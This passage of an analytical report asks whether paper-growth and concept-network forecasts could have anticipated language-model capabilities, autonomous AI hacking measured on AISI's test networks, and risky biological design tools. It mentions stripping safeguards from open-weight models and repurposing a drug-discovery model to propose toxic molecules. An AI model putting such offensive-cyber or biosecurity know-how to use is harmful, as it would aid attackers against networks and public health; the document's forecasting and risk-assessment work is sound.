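| 2020 | Natural language inference, text completion, neural conversation models | Yes | Partly | Partly |

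By a strict standard, the "method" would have to be transformers or large pre-trained models, and the "capability" would have to be a single model that can do many new tasks on request. None of the topics meets either requirement. In 2020, "conversation model" could mean a simple program for small talk, and the label gives no sign that such a model would soon write software.

The generous reading of the 2020 forecast also has to allow for luck. Because 27% of the AI clusters received a warning, any given language cluster had about a one-in-four chance of being on the list even if Rahkovsky and colleagues had picked clusters at random. If a judge would accept any one of five topics as a match, the chance of at least one match is

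1 − (1 − 0.268)^5 = 79%

Language also did not stand out in the forecast. About half of the 161 clusters were on computer vision and only 12% were on language, so an analyst who divided attention equally among the clusters would have given vision about four times as much as language.

The vision forecasts had a similar problem with methods. Generative adversarial networks ranked first on the 2018 list and among the vision clusters in 2020. They were the leading way to generate images at the time, but a few years later diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture, had largely replaced them. The forecasts were right that image generation was worth watching, but an analyst who followed only adversarial networks would have missed diffusion models.

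The lead times were also shorter than the forecast years suggest. Klavans and colleagues published the 2018 list in September 2020, over three months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Rahkovsky and colleagues used data up to October 2020 and published in April 2021, almost a year after GPT-3. Both forecasts therefore reached readers outside the research teams too late to serve as warnings of GPT-3. They were published 26 and 20 months before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT mainly made an existing capability easier to use and more widely available.

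CSET also counted the warnings using a broader definition of AI, which includes every cluster where more than 10% of the papers are about AI. On this definition, 597 of its 4,187 growth warnings (14%) were for AI clusters, whereas AI made up only 8% of the clusters that had already grown by at least 8% a year. The forecasts therefore correctly pointed to AI as a whole. But an analyst who studied one of the 597 clusters a day would have needed about 20 months to finish, and would still have had to work out which ones could lead to a dangerous capability.

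### Capabilities that came from scale

Growth forecasts work best when progress needs many papers, but the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mainly needed a company willing to pay for a lot of computing power. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, with nearly the same design and the same training task of predicting the next word.

GPT-3 could learn a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it. To make BERT sort customer complaints by subject, a developer had to train it further on labelled examples, often thousands of them. With GPT-3, the developer could write a few complaints and their subjects in the prompt, add a new complaint, and let the model continue the pattern, without changing its parameters. The smaller GPT-2 had shown some signs of this ability, but its results were usually too poor to be useful.

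OpenAI's arithmetic tests of GPT-3 show how much model size mattered. Given some worked examples in the prompt, a version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half of the time, while the full model was almost always right. With three-digit numbers, the smaller version was right less than 10% of the time and the full model about 80%. This improvement did not come from a growing body of research on teaching language models to add, so a method based on finding growing topics could not have detected it.

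The scaling laws did give some notice, four months before GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers found that if a model has enough data and computing power, its average error L in predicting text falls steadily as the number of parameters N rises:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

A model 117 times as large should therefore have about 30% less error, since 117^(−0.076) is about 0.70. A specialist who read this in January 2020 could have expected larger models to predict text better, and companies to build them. But the formula does not show how low the error must be before a model can add three-digit numbers or write a computer virus. A cluster forecast would have counted this paper as one more publication on its topic.

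Model size was a better signal than the number of papers. The largest version of BERT had 340 million parameters in October 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion four months later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion 15 months after that. Anyone could have collected these figures from the developers' papers. The formula behind the 2018 and 2020 forecasts could not use them, because none of its four indicators measures any property of the models.

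The growth forecasts still had some value as a guide to what to read. The success of BERT drew many researchers to language models, and a warning about text completion in 2020 could have led an analyst to the right papers and, through them, to learn about scale. But the analyst would also have needed time to read about many other topics.

### Indicators applied in hindsight

In *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model*, Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2022) come close to directly testing whether emergence indicators would have found language models. They searched a large index of journal and conference papers for work from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned artificial intelligence, neural networks or machine learning, and kept the 4,992 most relevant papers. They also collected 5,000 patents from 2018 and 2019. Each term's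 emergence score combines its growth, its novelty, the number of authors and organisations involved, its citations, and its appearances in patents.

Convolutional neural networks scored highest, at 63.05. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, came second, at 55.40. Both were important technologies of the decade, so the method had some success. But none of the 14 highest-scoring terms refers to transformers or language models. Two of them, LSTM and recurrent neural networks, are older designs that read text one word at a time, and transformers were already replacing them. Several others, such as "health care", "clinical practice" and "big data", are too general to help identify a new capability.

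Ghaemmaghami and colleagues also applied the term-scoring method of Porter, Garner and colleagues to the same papers. It gave the highest scores to "machine learning", "deep learning" and "neural networks", which are even broader terms. An AI expert considered the new method's list more accurate, but this was a judgement in hindsight, and convolutional networks were already well known in the field by 2019.

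Ghaemmaghami and colleagues used BERT to extract terms from the papers, so it was already a standard research tool when they did their study. BERT did not appear in their results, likely for several reasons. One part of their growth score compares a term's use in the last three years with its use in the first three, and BERT was only about a year old when the data ended. The search may also have missed relevant papers. The abstract of the original BERT paper calls it a "language representation model" and contains none of the three search phrases, so the search would not have found the paper unless its database record included other text that matched.

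CSET's Map of Science picked out language models once the literature was large enough. In *Red-hot topics in AI research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) looked for clusters that had at least 2,000 articles from the previous five years and were growing faster than 90% of all clusters. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters qualified. Of these, 21 were related to AI, led by the one on large language models. The list also included clusters on models that write computer code and models that leak confidential training data, both relevant to security.

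This result is useful for anyone who wants to know where researchers are working now, but a filter that requires thousands of recent articles can only confirm that a technology has arrived. ETO describes language models' first-place ranking as unsurprising.

### Predicting which concepts will meet

Some researchers try to predict new combinations of ideas instead of growth. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to AI research in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*. They extracted 64,719 concepts, such as "neural network" and "decision tree", from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers on arXiv from 1992 to 2020. They then built a network linking concepts that appear in the same title or abstract. About 18 million of the roughly 2.1 billion possible pairs are linked.

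The task is to predict which unlinked pairs will gain a link within one, three or five years. In the five-year version, a model learns from the links that formed between 2011 and 2016. It then ranks 10 million pairs that were still unlinked in 2016 by their chance of having a link in 2021. The transformer, BERT and GPT-3 all appeared between 2016 and 2021. Some of the methods came from Science4Cast, a 2021 competition that used the three-year version.

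The best methods reached an AUC of 0.93. For pairs that at least three papers later combined, the AUC was above 0.995. Krenn and colleagues call this second result almost deterministic and cannot yet explain it.

With so many pairs, even these scores allow many false alarms. At an AUC of 0.93, nearly 700,000 pairs that never gain a link would rank above the average pair that does, and at 0.995 about 50,000 would. The correct forecasts are also too numerous to study, since 1% to 3% of the pairs, or 100,000 to 300,000, gained a link.

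One simple method, which ranks pairs of concepts by the total number of links the two already have, shows why so many links are predictable. It did better than some of the machine learning methods, though not as well as the best. "Neural network" has more links than any other concept, so the method gives a high score to almost any new pairing with it. An analyst would mostly learn that researchers will try popular techniques on more problems. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a link does not show how important it is, and that the most predictable combinations may be the least surprising.

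The network did capture one broad change in AI. The most connected concept was "decision tree" in 1994 and "logic program" in 2000, and it has been "neural network" since 2015. A small share of the concepts also accounted for a growing share of the links. Krenn and colleagues suggest that this may be because AI researchers were concentrating on a few successful methods, especially deep learning. An analyst could have seen from this which general approach was becoming dominant, but not what it would soon be able to do.

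A more serious weakness for early warning is that the method can only combine concepts already on its list. Krenn and colleagues drew up the list from papers up to 2020, and it includes "BERT model". A forecaster in 2016 could not have included it, because BERT did not exist yet. Krenn and colleagues tested for leakage, and the effect on the overall AUC is probably small, since new terms account for few of the pairs. But the new terms may be the ones an analyst most needs. The researchers list predicting new concepts as a problem for future work.

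### Predicting which combinations will matter

In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) tried to predict importance as well. They built a similar network of 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, and recorded how often researchers cited the papers behind each link. They trained a neural network on changes between 2016 and 2019, then used it to predict which unlinked pairs of concepts would collect many citations between 2019 and 2022. The test is realistic because the training data end where the test period begins, except that the concept list again came from later papers.

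The AUC was 0.948 for predicting which pairs would reach at least 100 citations. But a pair needs a paper before it can have any citations, so much of this score may come from predicting which pairs will gain a link at all. Gu and Krenn checked this by testing how well the network could separate pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, using only pairs that did gain a link. The AUC fell to about 0.67, so the network had learned something about impact, but much less than a reader might infer from the first score.

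Their results also allow an estimate of precision, the share of warnings that are correct. The 10 million pairs in the test received an average of 0.029 citations each, or about 290,000 in total, so at most 29,000 pairs can have had ten or more. At one cut-off that Gu and Krenn report, the network gives a warning for 83% of these pairs, but also for 10% of the others. That means at most 24,000 correct warnings and nearly a million false alarms, so precision is no higher than 2.4%. Precision would be much higher at a stricter cut-off, since the highest-ranked pairs had over a thousand times as many citations as the average.

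When Gu and Krenn applied the method to all 694 million pairs that were unlinked in January 2023, the top prediction was "renewable energy" with "cancer cell". They call this a very high-risk bet. Both subjects are large and heavily cited, which probably explains the high score, but it is hard to see what a project combining them would be. Gu and Krenn hope to suggest ideas to scientists, who can easily ignore a strange one. The method would be much less useful to an official who had to investigate each suggestion as a possible threat.

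Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, report the highest scores for a range of fields. They used standard concepts from OpenAlex, an open index of research, to make forecasts one to five years ahead for quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. The AUC was between 0.954 and 0.967 in all four fields. Their model also estimates how many papers will combine two concepts, typically to within a factor of two. Experts can see which features produced each forecast. One of the most important is the number of neighbours the two concepts share, with rare neighbours counting for more.

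Maillart and colleagues present these scores as an improvement on earlier models, but the tasks differ. Krenn and colleagues tested only pairs that had no link yet. Maillart and colleagues drew a new network for each year and predicted whether a pair, already linked or not, would be linked in a later year's network. For the longer forecasts, the most informative feature was whether the pair was already linked. Some of the high AUC therefore comes from predicting that researchers will keep combining ideas they already combine, which is easier than predicting a new combination.

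The five-year forecasts also have some leakage. Maillart and colleagues tested the model on links in 2022 and 2023 and trained it on all earlier outcomes. A five-year forecast for 2023 starts from the network of 2018, but the model's training data included links that formed between 2019 and 2021. The one-year forecasts do not have this problem, and their scores are about the same, so the leakage may not have made much difference.

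The number of AI papers would probably be harder for the model to estimate. The errors in its paper estimates grew faster in quantum computing and robotics, where the literature expanded by 15% to 23% a year, than in the two slower-growing fields. In the period that Krenn and colleagues studied, the number of AI papers on arXiv grew by about 44% a year, doubling about every 23 months.

Maillart and colleagues predict new and strengthening links, which they regard as a necessary step towards a breakthrough. Despite their study's title, they do not claim to predict breakthroughs directly. They have not yet tested whether the predicted links lead to unusually important work. Their forecasts for quantum computing matched experts' expectations, which makes the forecasts plausible but also means the experts may not have needed them.

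### Concept pairs and capabilities

Suppose a forecaster in 2019 had predicted that researchers would soon combine "language model" with "few-shot learning". The prediction would have closely matched the title of the GPT-3 paper. But a paper reporting that language models cannot learn from a few examples would have fulfilled it equally well, because the network records only that the two terms appear together. The prediction also would not have indicated how large a model had to be, which tasks it could do, or how reliably.

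A capability can also improve enormously without creating a new link between concepts. Researchers had been applying neural networks to translation, question answering and programming for years before GPT-3, so these pairs were no longer new links to forecast. If one model writes a working program in 1% of attempts and its successor does so in 90%, the papers about them may contain the same concepts. Maillart and colleagues' forecasting model could predict that more papers will combine those concepts, but not that the success rate will rise.

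## Autonomous hacking by AI, 2023 to 2026

Autonomous hacking allows a direct comparison between publication signals and capability tests. Researchers have published openly on it since 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured models' hacking ability over the same period. Most of the papers are about penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Researchers have built agents to do this work. These agents are language models that can use software tools, examine the results and decide what to do next. Someone could use the same agents to attack a network without permission.

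### The growth of the literature

According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), the first paper to use language models for penetration testing was *Getting pwn'd by AI*, in 2023. In 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* reported that agents could find weaknesses in websites without human help.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers up to June 2026. The early systems only gave advice, so a person had to carry out each step and report the result. Later systems used tools themselves or divided the work among several agents, and some recent ones learn by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade. The table shows the number of papers alongside the progress that AISI measured.

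| Period | Papers | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | AISI begins to track hacking ability |
| 2024 | 13 | The best models can barely complete beginner-level tasks |
| 2025 | 37 | A model completes an expert-level task for the first time |
| January to June 2026 | 29 | A model completes an attack on a small test network |
| July to December 2026 | – | Two models complete attacks on AISI's hardest network |

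The number of papers nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, far more than the 8% annual growth that counts as extreme. It rose more slowly in 2026, with 29 papers in six months, or 58 a year at that rate, though the survey may not include some of the latest ones.

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) used a stricter definition and found 54 papers that present a working autonomous attack system. Their search of Scopus, the index behind the original growth forecasts, returned 215 papers, but only 35 (about one in six) qualified. They found the other 19 by following citations from two early papers. The Scopus search therefore missed at least a third of the relevant papers, mainly because many exist only as preprints.

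### Whether a growth forecast would have included it

If the 81 papers in the survey had formed a cluster of their own, it would have first reached the minimum size that Rahkovsky and colleagues set, 20 papers in twelve months, during 2025. CSET published its forecasts from data up to the end of 2025 in July 2026, three months after a model completed an attack on AISI's first test network.

These papers may belong to a cluster that also contains older research on automated penetration testing. That cluster could have qualified sooner, but its growth would have been a less specific sign of progress in AI hacking.

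*Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*, from CSET's ETO, identifies 84 clusters in the Map of Science related to both subjects. Eight of them had at least 1,000 new articles in five years and were growing faster than 90% of all clusters. ETO names five of the eight, and none is about hacking agents. The fastest-growing, "Security and Safety of Language Models", may include some papers on models as attackers, but its title suggests that most are about protecting the models. The other four are about detecting AI-generated text, producing synthetic data, and training models on private data without collecting it in one place.

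The literature on hacking agents, with 81 papers in three and a half years, could not have met the size requirement by itself. Users of the map can lower this requirement, and an analyst could reasonably look through all 84 clusters. But that analyst would already need to think AI hacking was worth investigating.

### The first test networks

AISI uses two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden data. These tasks test separate skills, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps on several machines. AISI therefore also builds simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack.

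One of these networks, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

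The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had deliberately built a weak route into the systems, and the attacker started with access to the network. Nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

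A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could be luck. However, the new version also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### The hardest network

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. This time AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models completed the attack in every finished run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never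 did. The table uses figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, though even that would be very high for such a test. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different instructions.

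AISI told the models to take administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further help. They had no internet access or login details. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to the attack. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

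Other differences could have made the task harder or easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better supporting software or a larger budget might improve them.

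*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most of these cases involved basic weaknesses, so they are weaker evidence of skill than Zero Energy, but they show that autonomous intrusions can happen outside a simulated network.

### What a count of papers leaves out

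At the end of 2025, an analyst could have seen from paper counts that research on hacking agents was growing fast, and from the papers themselves that the agents needed less and less human help. The analyst could not have worked out from this which model would first complete a network attack, in which month, or against what defences.

Much of the progress came from the general-purpose models on which researchers build these agents. Happe and Cito point out that an agent automatically becomes more dangerous as its underlying model improves. The Zero Energy results illustrate this, since AISI used the same network for all three models and the newer ones succeeded where the older one had failed. Papers on hacking agents would not have shown how OpenAI had improved its models, and frontier labs publish little about training.

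Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined, nine mentioned that future models would change how well the agents worked, and only two said explicitly that better models would also make the agents easier to misuse.

Even specialists who read the literature closely can fall behind the latest test results. In July 2026, the survey by He and colleagues listed limited performance on multi-stage attacks as an open problem, three months after Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which left room for improvement, but 52 of the 81 papers in the survey dated from before 2026 and could not have tested it.

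### A three-year forecast and a two-month change

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but Astra, unveiled at most about two months later, did so in every completed run.

CSET forecasts growth three years ahead, partly because publication data are too slow for forecasts of less than two years. A forecast made at the end of 2025 covers growth up to the end of 2028, so it would have been the same in July and September 2026. It is a forecast of paper counts, so it could have come true even if GPT-6 Astra had failed every run.

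A great deal can change within three years. AISI measures the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow over three years by a factor of

2^(36/4.7) ≈ 200

If the best model at the start of the period could complete 16-minute tasks, the best model at the end could complete tasks that take about 54 hours. The two models would pose very different dangers, but the same growth forecast would cover both.

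Gradual progress can also have sudden effects. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes them all with probability p^32. This is 19% when p is 95% and 72% when p is 99%, so a modest improvement at each step can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. These figures are not estimates for The Last Ones, because real models can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others.

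Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also suggest that GPT-6 Astra's progress was less abrupt than the Zero Energy results alone imply. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and success on hard tasks from 17% to 39%. Neither model completed any of the most difficult tasks.

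### The value of a rough warning

A rough warning in 2024 could have been useful to defenders even if it did not name a month or a model, because replacing old computer systems and training security staff can take years. Much of the preparation is the same whichever model comes first. After the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI recommended installing security updates, restricting access and keeping good records of network activity, none of which requires a precise forecast.

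But most organisations already had good reasons to take these steps. If a measure costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million, it is worthwhile once the chance of that loss exceeds 5%. A warning should therefore change the decision if it raises the estimated chance from 3% to 8%, but not if it raises it from 20% to 40%. For years, ordinary criminals have probably made the chance of loss high enough to justify basic security. Even so, the head of the NCSC said that organisations had tolerated vulnerabilities "for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Another general warning might not have persuaded many of them to act.

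Rough warnings are probably more useful to governments deciding whether to fund tests or new defences. AISI prepared early, but the growth of this literature cannot have prompted its work, which began in 2023. The survey counts only two papers on hacking agents from that year.

Several responses in 2026 followed capability tests, and OpenAI's in particular depended on knowing what a specific model could do. In August, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after the model reached, in safety testing, what the company classes as critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, days later, the company offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. AISI built harder networks after The Last Ones, and NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after Zero Energy.

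Security conferences have responded more directly to the risks of published research. Happe and Cito examined the 2026 rules of six leading conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that do not meet their ethical requirements. These rules apply to security research in general. They may limit what researchers publish, but they do not prepare a company for an attack.

### Trends in test scores

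Test scores can give earlier warning if they improve steadily enough to extrapolate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both trends correctly predicted improvement, but Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either predicted.

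These errors matter more over longer periods. Starting from 16-minute tasks, the November estimate implies tasks of about 21 minutes after three months and six hours after three years. The February estimate implies about 25 minutes and 54 hours. Test-score trends are therefore more useful for planning a few months ahead than for forecasting three years ahead.

The February estimate did not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out single models gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But AISI cannot extend the trend much further with the same tasks, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also describes its curve as a summary of past results, not a prediction.

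Capability tests can have their own form of leakage, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. He and colleagues survey one paper that reports 71 cases of memorised solutions and a 29% fall in success when those cases were removed. Zero Energy was less exposed to this problem because it was new and AISI had not written a solution for it.

Testers sometimes publish their results only after a model is released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it, but published the results about two weeks after the launch. Until then, organisations outside the testing process had to rely on OpenAI's own safety report, published on 17 November, for any warning.

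Defenders may have more time before attackers can run an equally capable model without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder reports that in AISI's research, the best open-weight models matched closed models from four to five months earlier on 70 hacking tasks. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The gap is wider on the simulated networks, so a test of a closed model could still give defenders several months' notice. Attackers who use the closed model through stolen accounts or illegal resellers would not have to wait.

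### Expert forecasts

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. Over the following months, software makers issued security updates at record rates. The warning may not have been the cause, because AI was also helping them find more weaknesses. By late September, observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks.

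Two months later, NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If this is the change that the Five Eyes had in mind, their warning came about three months early. But they had not said how large a rise would count, and NCSC, which is part of one of the alliance's agencies, gave no figures in this assessment, so the forecast cannot be scored in the same way as those for growth in papers. The head of NCSC also warned on 3 November of an unprecedented rise in the coming months, but the increase that the agency later reported had already begun.

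Experts have also misjudged the tests. AISI's chief executive expected Zero Energy to challenge models for much longer, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. Given this record, officials planning defences should allow for faster progress than either specialists or recent trends suggest.

Some official forecasts cover longer periods. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This comes closer to forecasting danger than predictions about papers or test scores do, and people can check it in 2028 if NCSC specifies which attacks count as AI-powered.

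The rise in attacks also suggests that analysts could have followed this danger more closely by finding working software in the open literature and testing it with each new model than by counting publications. NCSC attributes much of the rise to attackers using software originally built for penetration testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Happe and Cito found that 39% of the systems in the 54 papers they reviewed were publicly available, though NCSC does not trace the attacks to those systems.

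## AI tools for biological design

Publication signals should work better for biological design tools than for hacking agents, because more of the progress happens in public. A biological design tool is an AI model that predicts how a biological molecule will behave or proposes a new one. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, reported that universities produce the vast majority of the publicly documented tools. It found nearly all of these tools by searching for papers, so its count is weak evidence about tools that companies keep private.

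### What the tools do

Some tools predict the properties of existing or altered sequences, and others propose new ones. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and similar tools estimate how a mutation would change a protein or a virus. Genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and can then write new DNA. One such model, Evo, was trained on 2.7 million microbial genomes, according to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*.

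Scientists use these tools to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, but some of the tools could also help an attacker. For example, a prediction of how a virus might change can help a vaccine developer prepare for new variants, but it could also help an attacker make the virus more dangerous.

Most of what the tools can do is still several steps from making a weapon. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) distinguish between predicting a structure, designing a working protein, writing a genome-length sequence, constructing a viable organism and making one with hazardous properties. They know of no published study in which researchers designed a new human pathogen with AI and showed in the laboratory that it worked.

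### The Global Risk Index

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) identifies a main difficulty in controlling misuse: knowing which properties of a tool make it risky. In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe tried to work this out tool by tool in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools.

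*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defines eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and targeted searches added 45, for a total of 1,131. (Chan and colleagues give a total of 1,107.) The literature search supplied 79% of the tools, and a monitor that relied on it alone would probably have missed many of the rest.

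From these, the team shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, then chose 57 finalists covering a range of tasks and designs. They scored each finalist on the capabilities that someone could misuse, and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores into a rating. The table uses Zakaria's percentages and the counts in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, and the last count is calculated from the total.

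| Rating | Finalists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Several of the Red tools can predict the effects of mutations in viruses that could cause pandemics. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. This share is partly a product of the scoring, which counts availability towards the rating and so makes open tools more likely to be Red. But Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers apparently did not restrict the riskier tools more than the others.

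The team deliberately picked advanced tools, so the 23% is not an estimate for biological tools in general. If none of the other 1,074 tools deserved a Red rating, the overall share would be 1.1%. The true share is probably between the two, but nobody has rated enough ordinary tools to estimate it.

The ratings are also judgements about what a tool could contribute to an attack, and the team did not intend them to replace direct tests. Smith, Rose and colleagues had already argued for CLTR, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, that reading the literature and consulting specialists was an effective and feasible alternative to testing. Testing is awkward because the surest way to find out whether a harmful design works is to make it. A Red rating does not predict an event by a certain date, so nobody can calculate its precision as they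 can for a growth forecast. Zakaria recommends that specialists urgently test the highest-priority tools in more depth.

### What a growth count would have shown

ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and biology* searches the Map of Science for fast-growing research without using expert ratings. It starts from more than 35,000 clusters related to AI or biology. It keeps those related to both that had at least 500 new articles in five years and a higher share of recent papers than 75% of all clusters.

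| | ETO's list | Global Risk Index |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Research clusters | Individual tools |
| Starting pool | Over 35,000 | 1,131 |
| Basis for selection | Size and share of recent papers | Capability, maturity and availability |
| Result | 15 clusters | 13 Red tools among 57 finalists |

ETO describes nine of the 15 clusters. Two are about predicting protein structures, two about interpreting large sets of biological measurements, two about finding drug targets and molecules, and three about diagnosing disease from images, including two on crops. An official looking for routes to a biological weapon could safely ignore the two crop clusters. The protein clusters are harder to judge because they could contain both harmless tools and tools that RAND would rate Red.

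A small cluster on a riskier subject would not have reached 500 articles. Epoch AI considers tools that predict pathogen properties particularly relevant to biosecurity, but they are a much smaller group than tools for designing proteins and drug molecules, which together make up nearly half of its database.

A lower size limit would not solve the problem, because Zakaria reports that all eight categories of tool in the index are growing rapidly. Suppose 90% of risky tools and 90% of harmless ones belong to growing topics. Learning that a tool's topic is growing would then leave the odds that it is risky unchanged. Growth could help identify risky tools only if their topics grew at a different rate from the others.

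A paper's stated purpose can also mislead. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used a model built for drug discovery to propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules within hours. An analyst relying on a growth count or a quick reading of the abstract would have classified the original model under medicine.

Experts can also tell whether a growing number of papers reflects an advance. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that specialists saw steady refinement but no fundamental shift in the months before April 2026. An earlier edition, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, drew on 21 experts to forecast the next three years. Such forecasts can take account of what a tool does, but they are harder to score than predictions of paper counts.

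### Keeping up with new tools

Expert reading is slow. Most of the 57 finalists appeared in the 18 months before the team's research, so an index that RAND updated every 18 months could miss much of the current frontier.

Epoch AI found roughly 34,000 candidate papers using categories and search terms from the index team. At five minutes per abstract, one person would need about 2,800 hours to screen them, well over a year of full-time work, so Epoch AI had language models read the abstracts, then the full papers, and extract the details. The resulting database contains 1,196 models released since about September 2024, including chatbots and research agents, which the index did not cover as such. Staff checked 72 of the most notable models by hand, as well as every entry that reported a safeguard.

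This search left out about 165 papers because Epoch AI would have had to buy each one separately. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) compared a database of protein engineering models with a more general one. The first contained three later versions of RFdiffusion, a well-known protein design tool, while the second had only the original. They conclude that general lists of AI models undercount specialised tools.

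Epoch AI's database describes models but does not rate their danger. RAND is trying to combine the two approaches in its Risk Index Observatory. Under its plan, software would search the web for new tools in near-real time, a language model would screen their technical descriptions, and experts would review the tools that look most concerning. This could cut the delay from many months to weeks. But the alert would still come after the tool's release, and if the tool was open source, people could already have copied it.

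RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools. Developers could use it before publishing anything, earlier than any literature search could give a warning. However, it depends on developers choosing to use it and answering honestly.

### Whether to publish the list

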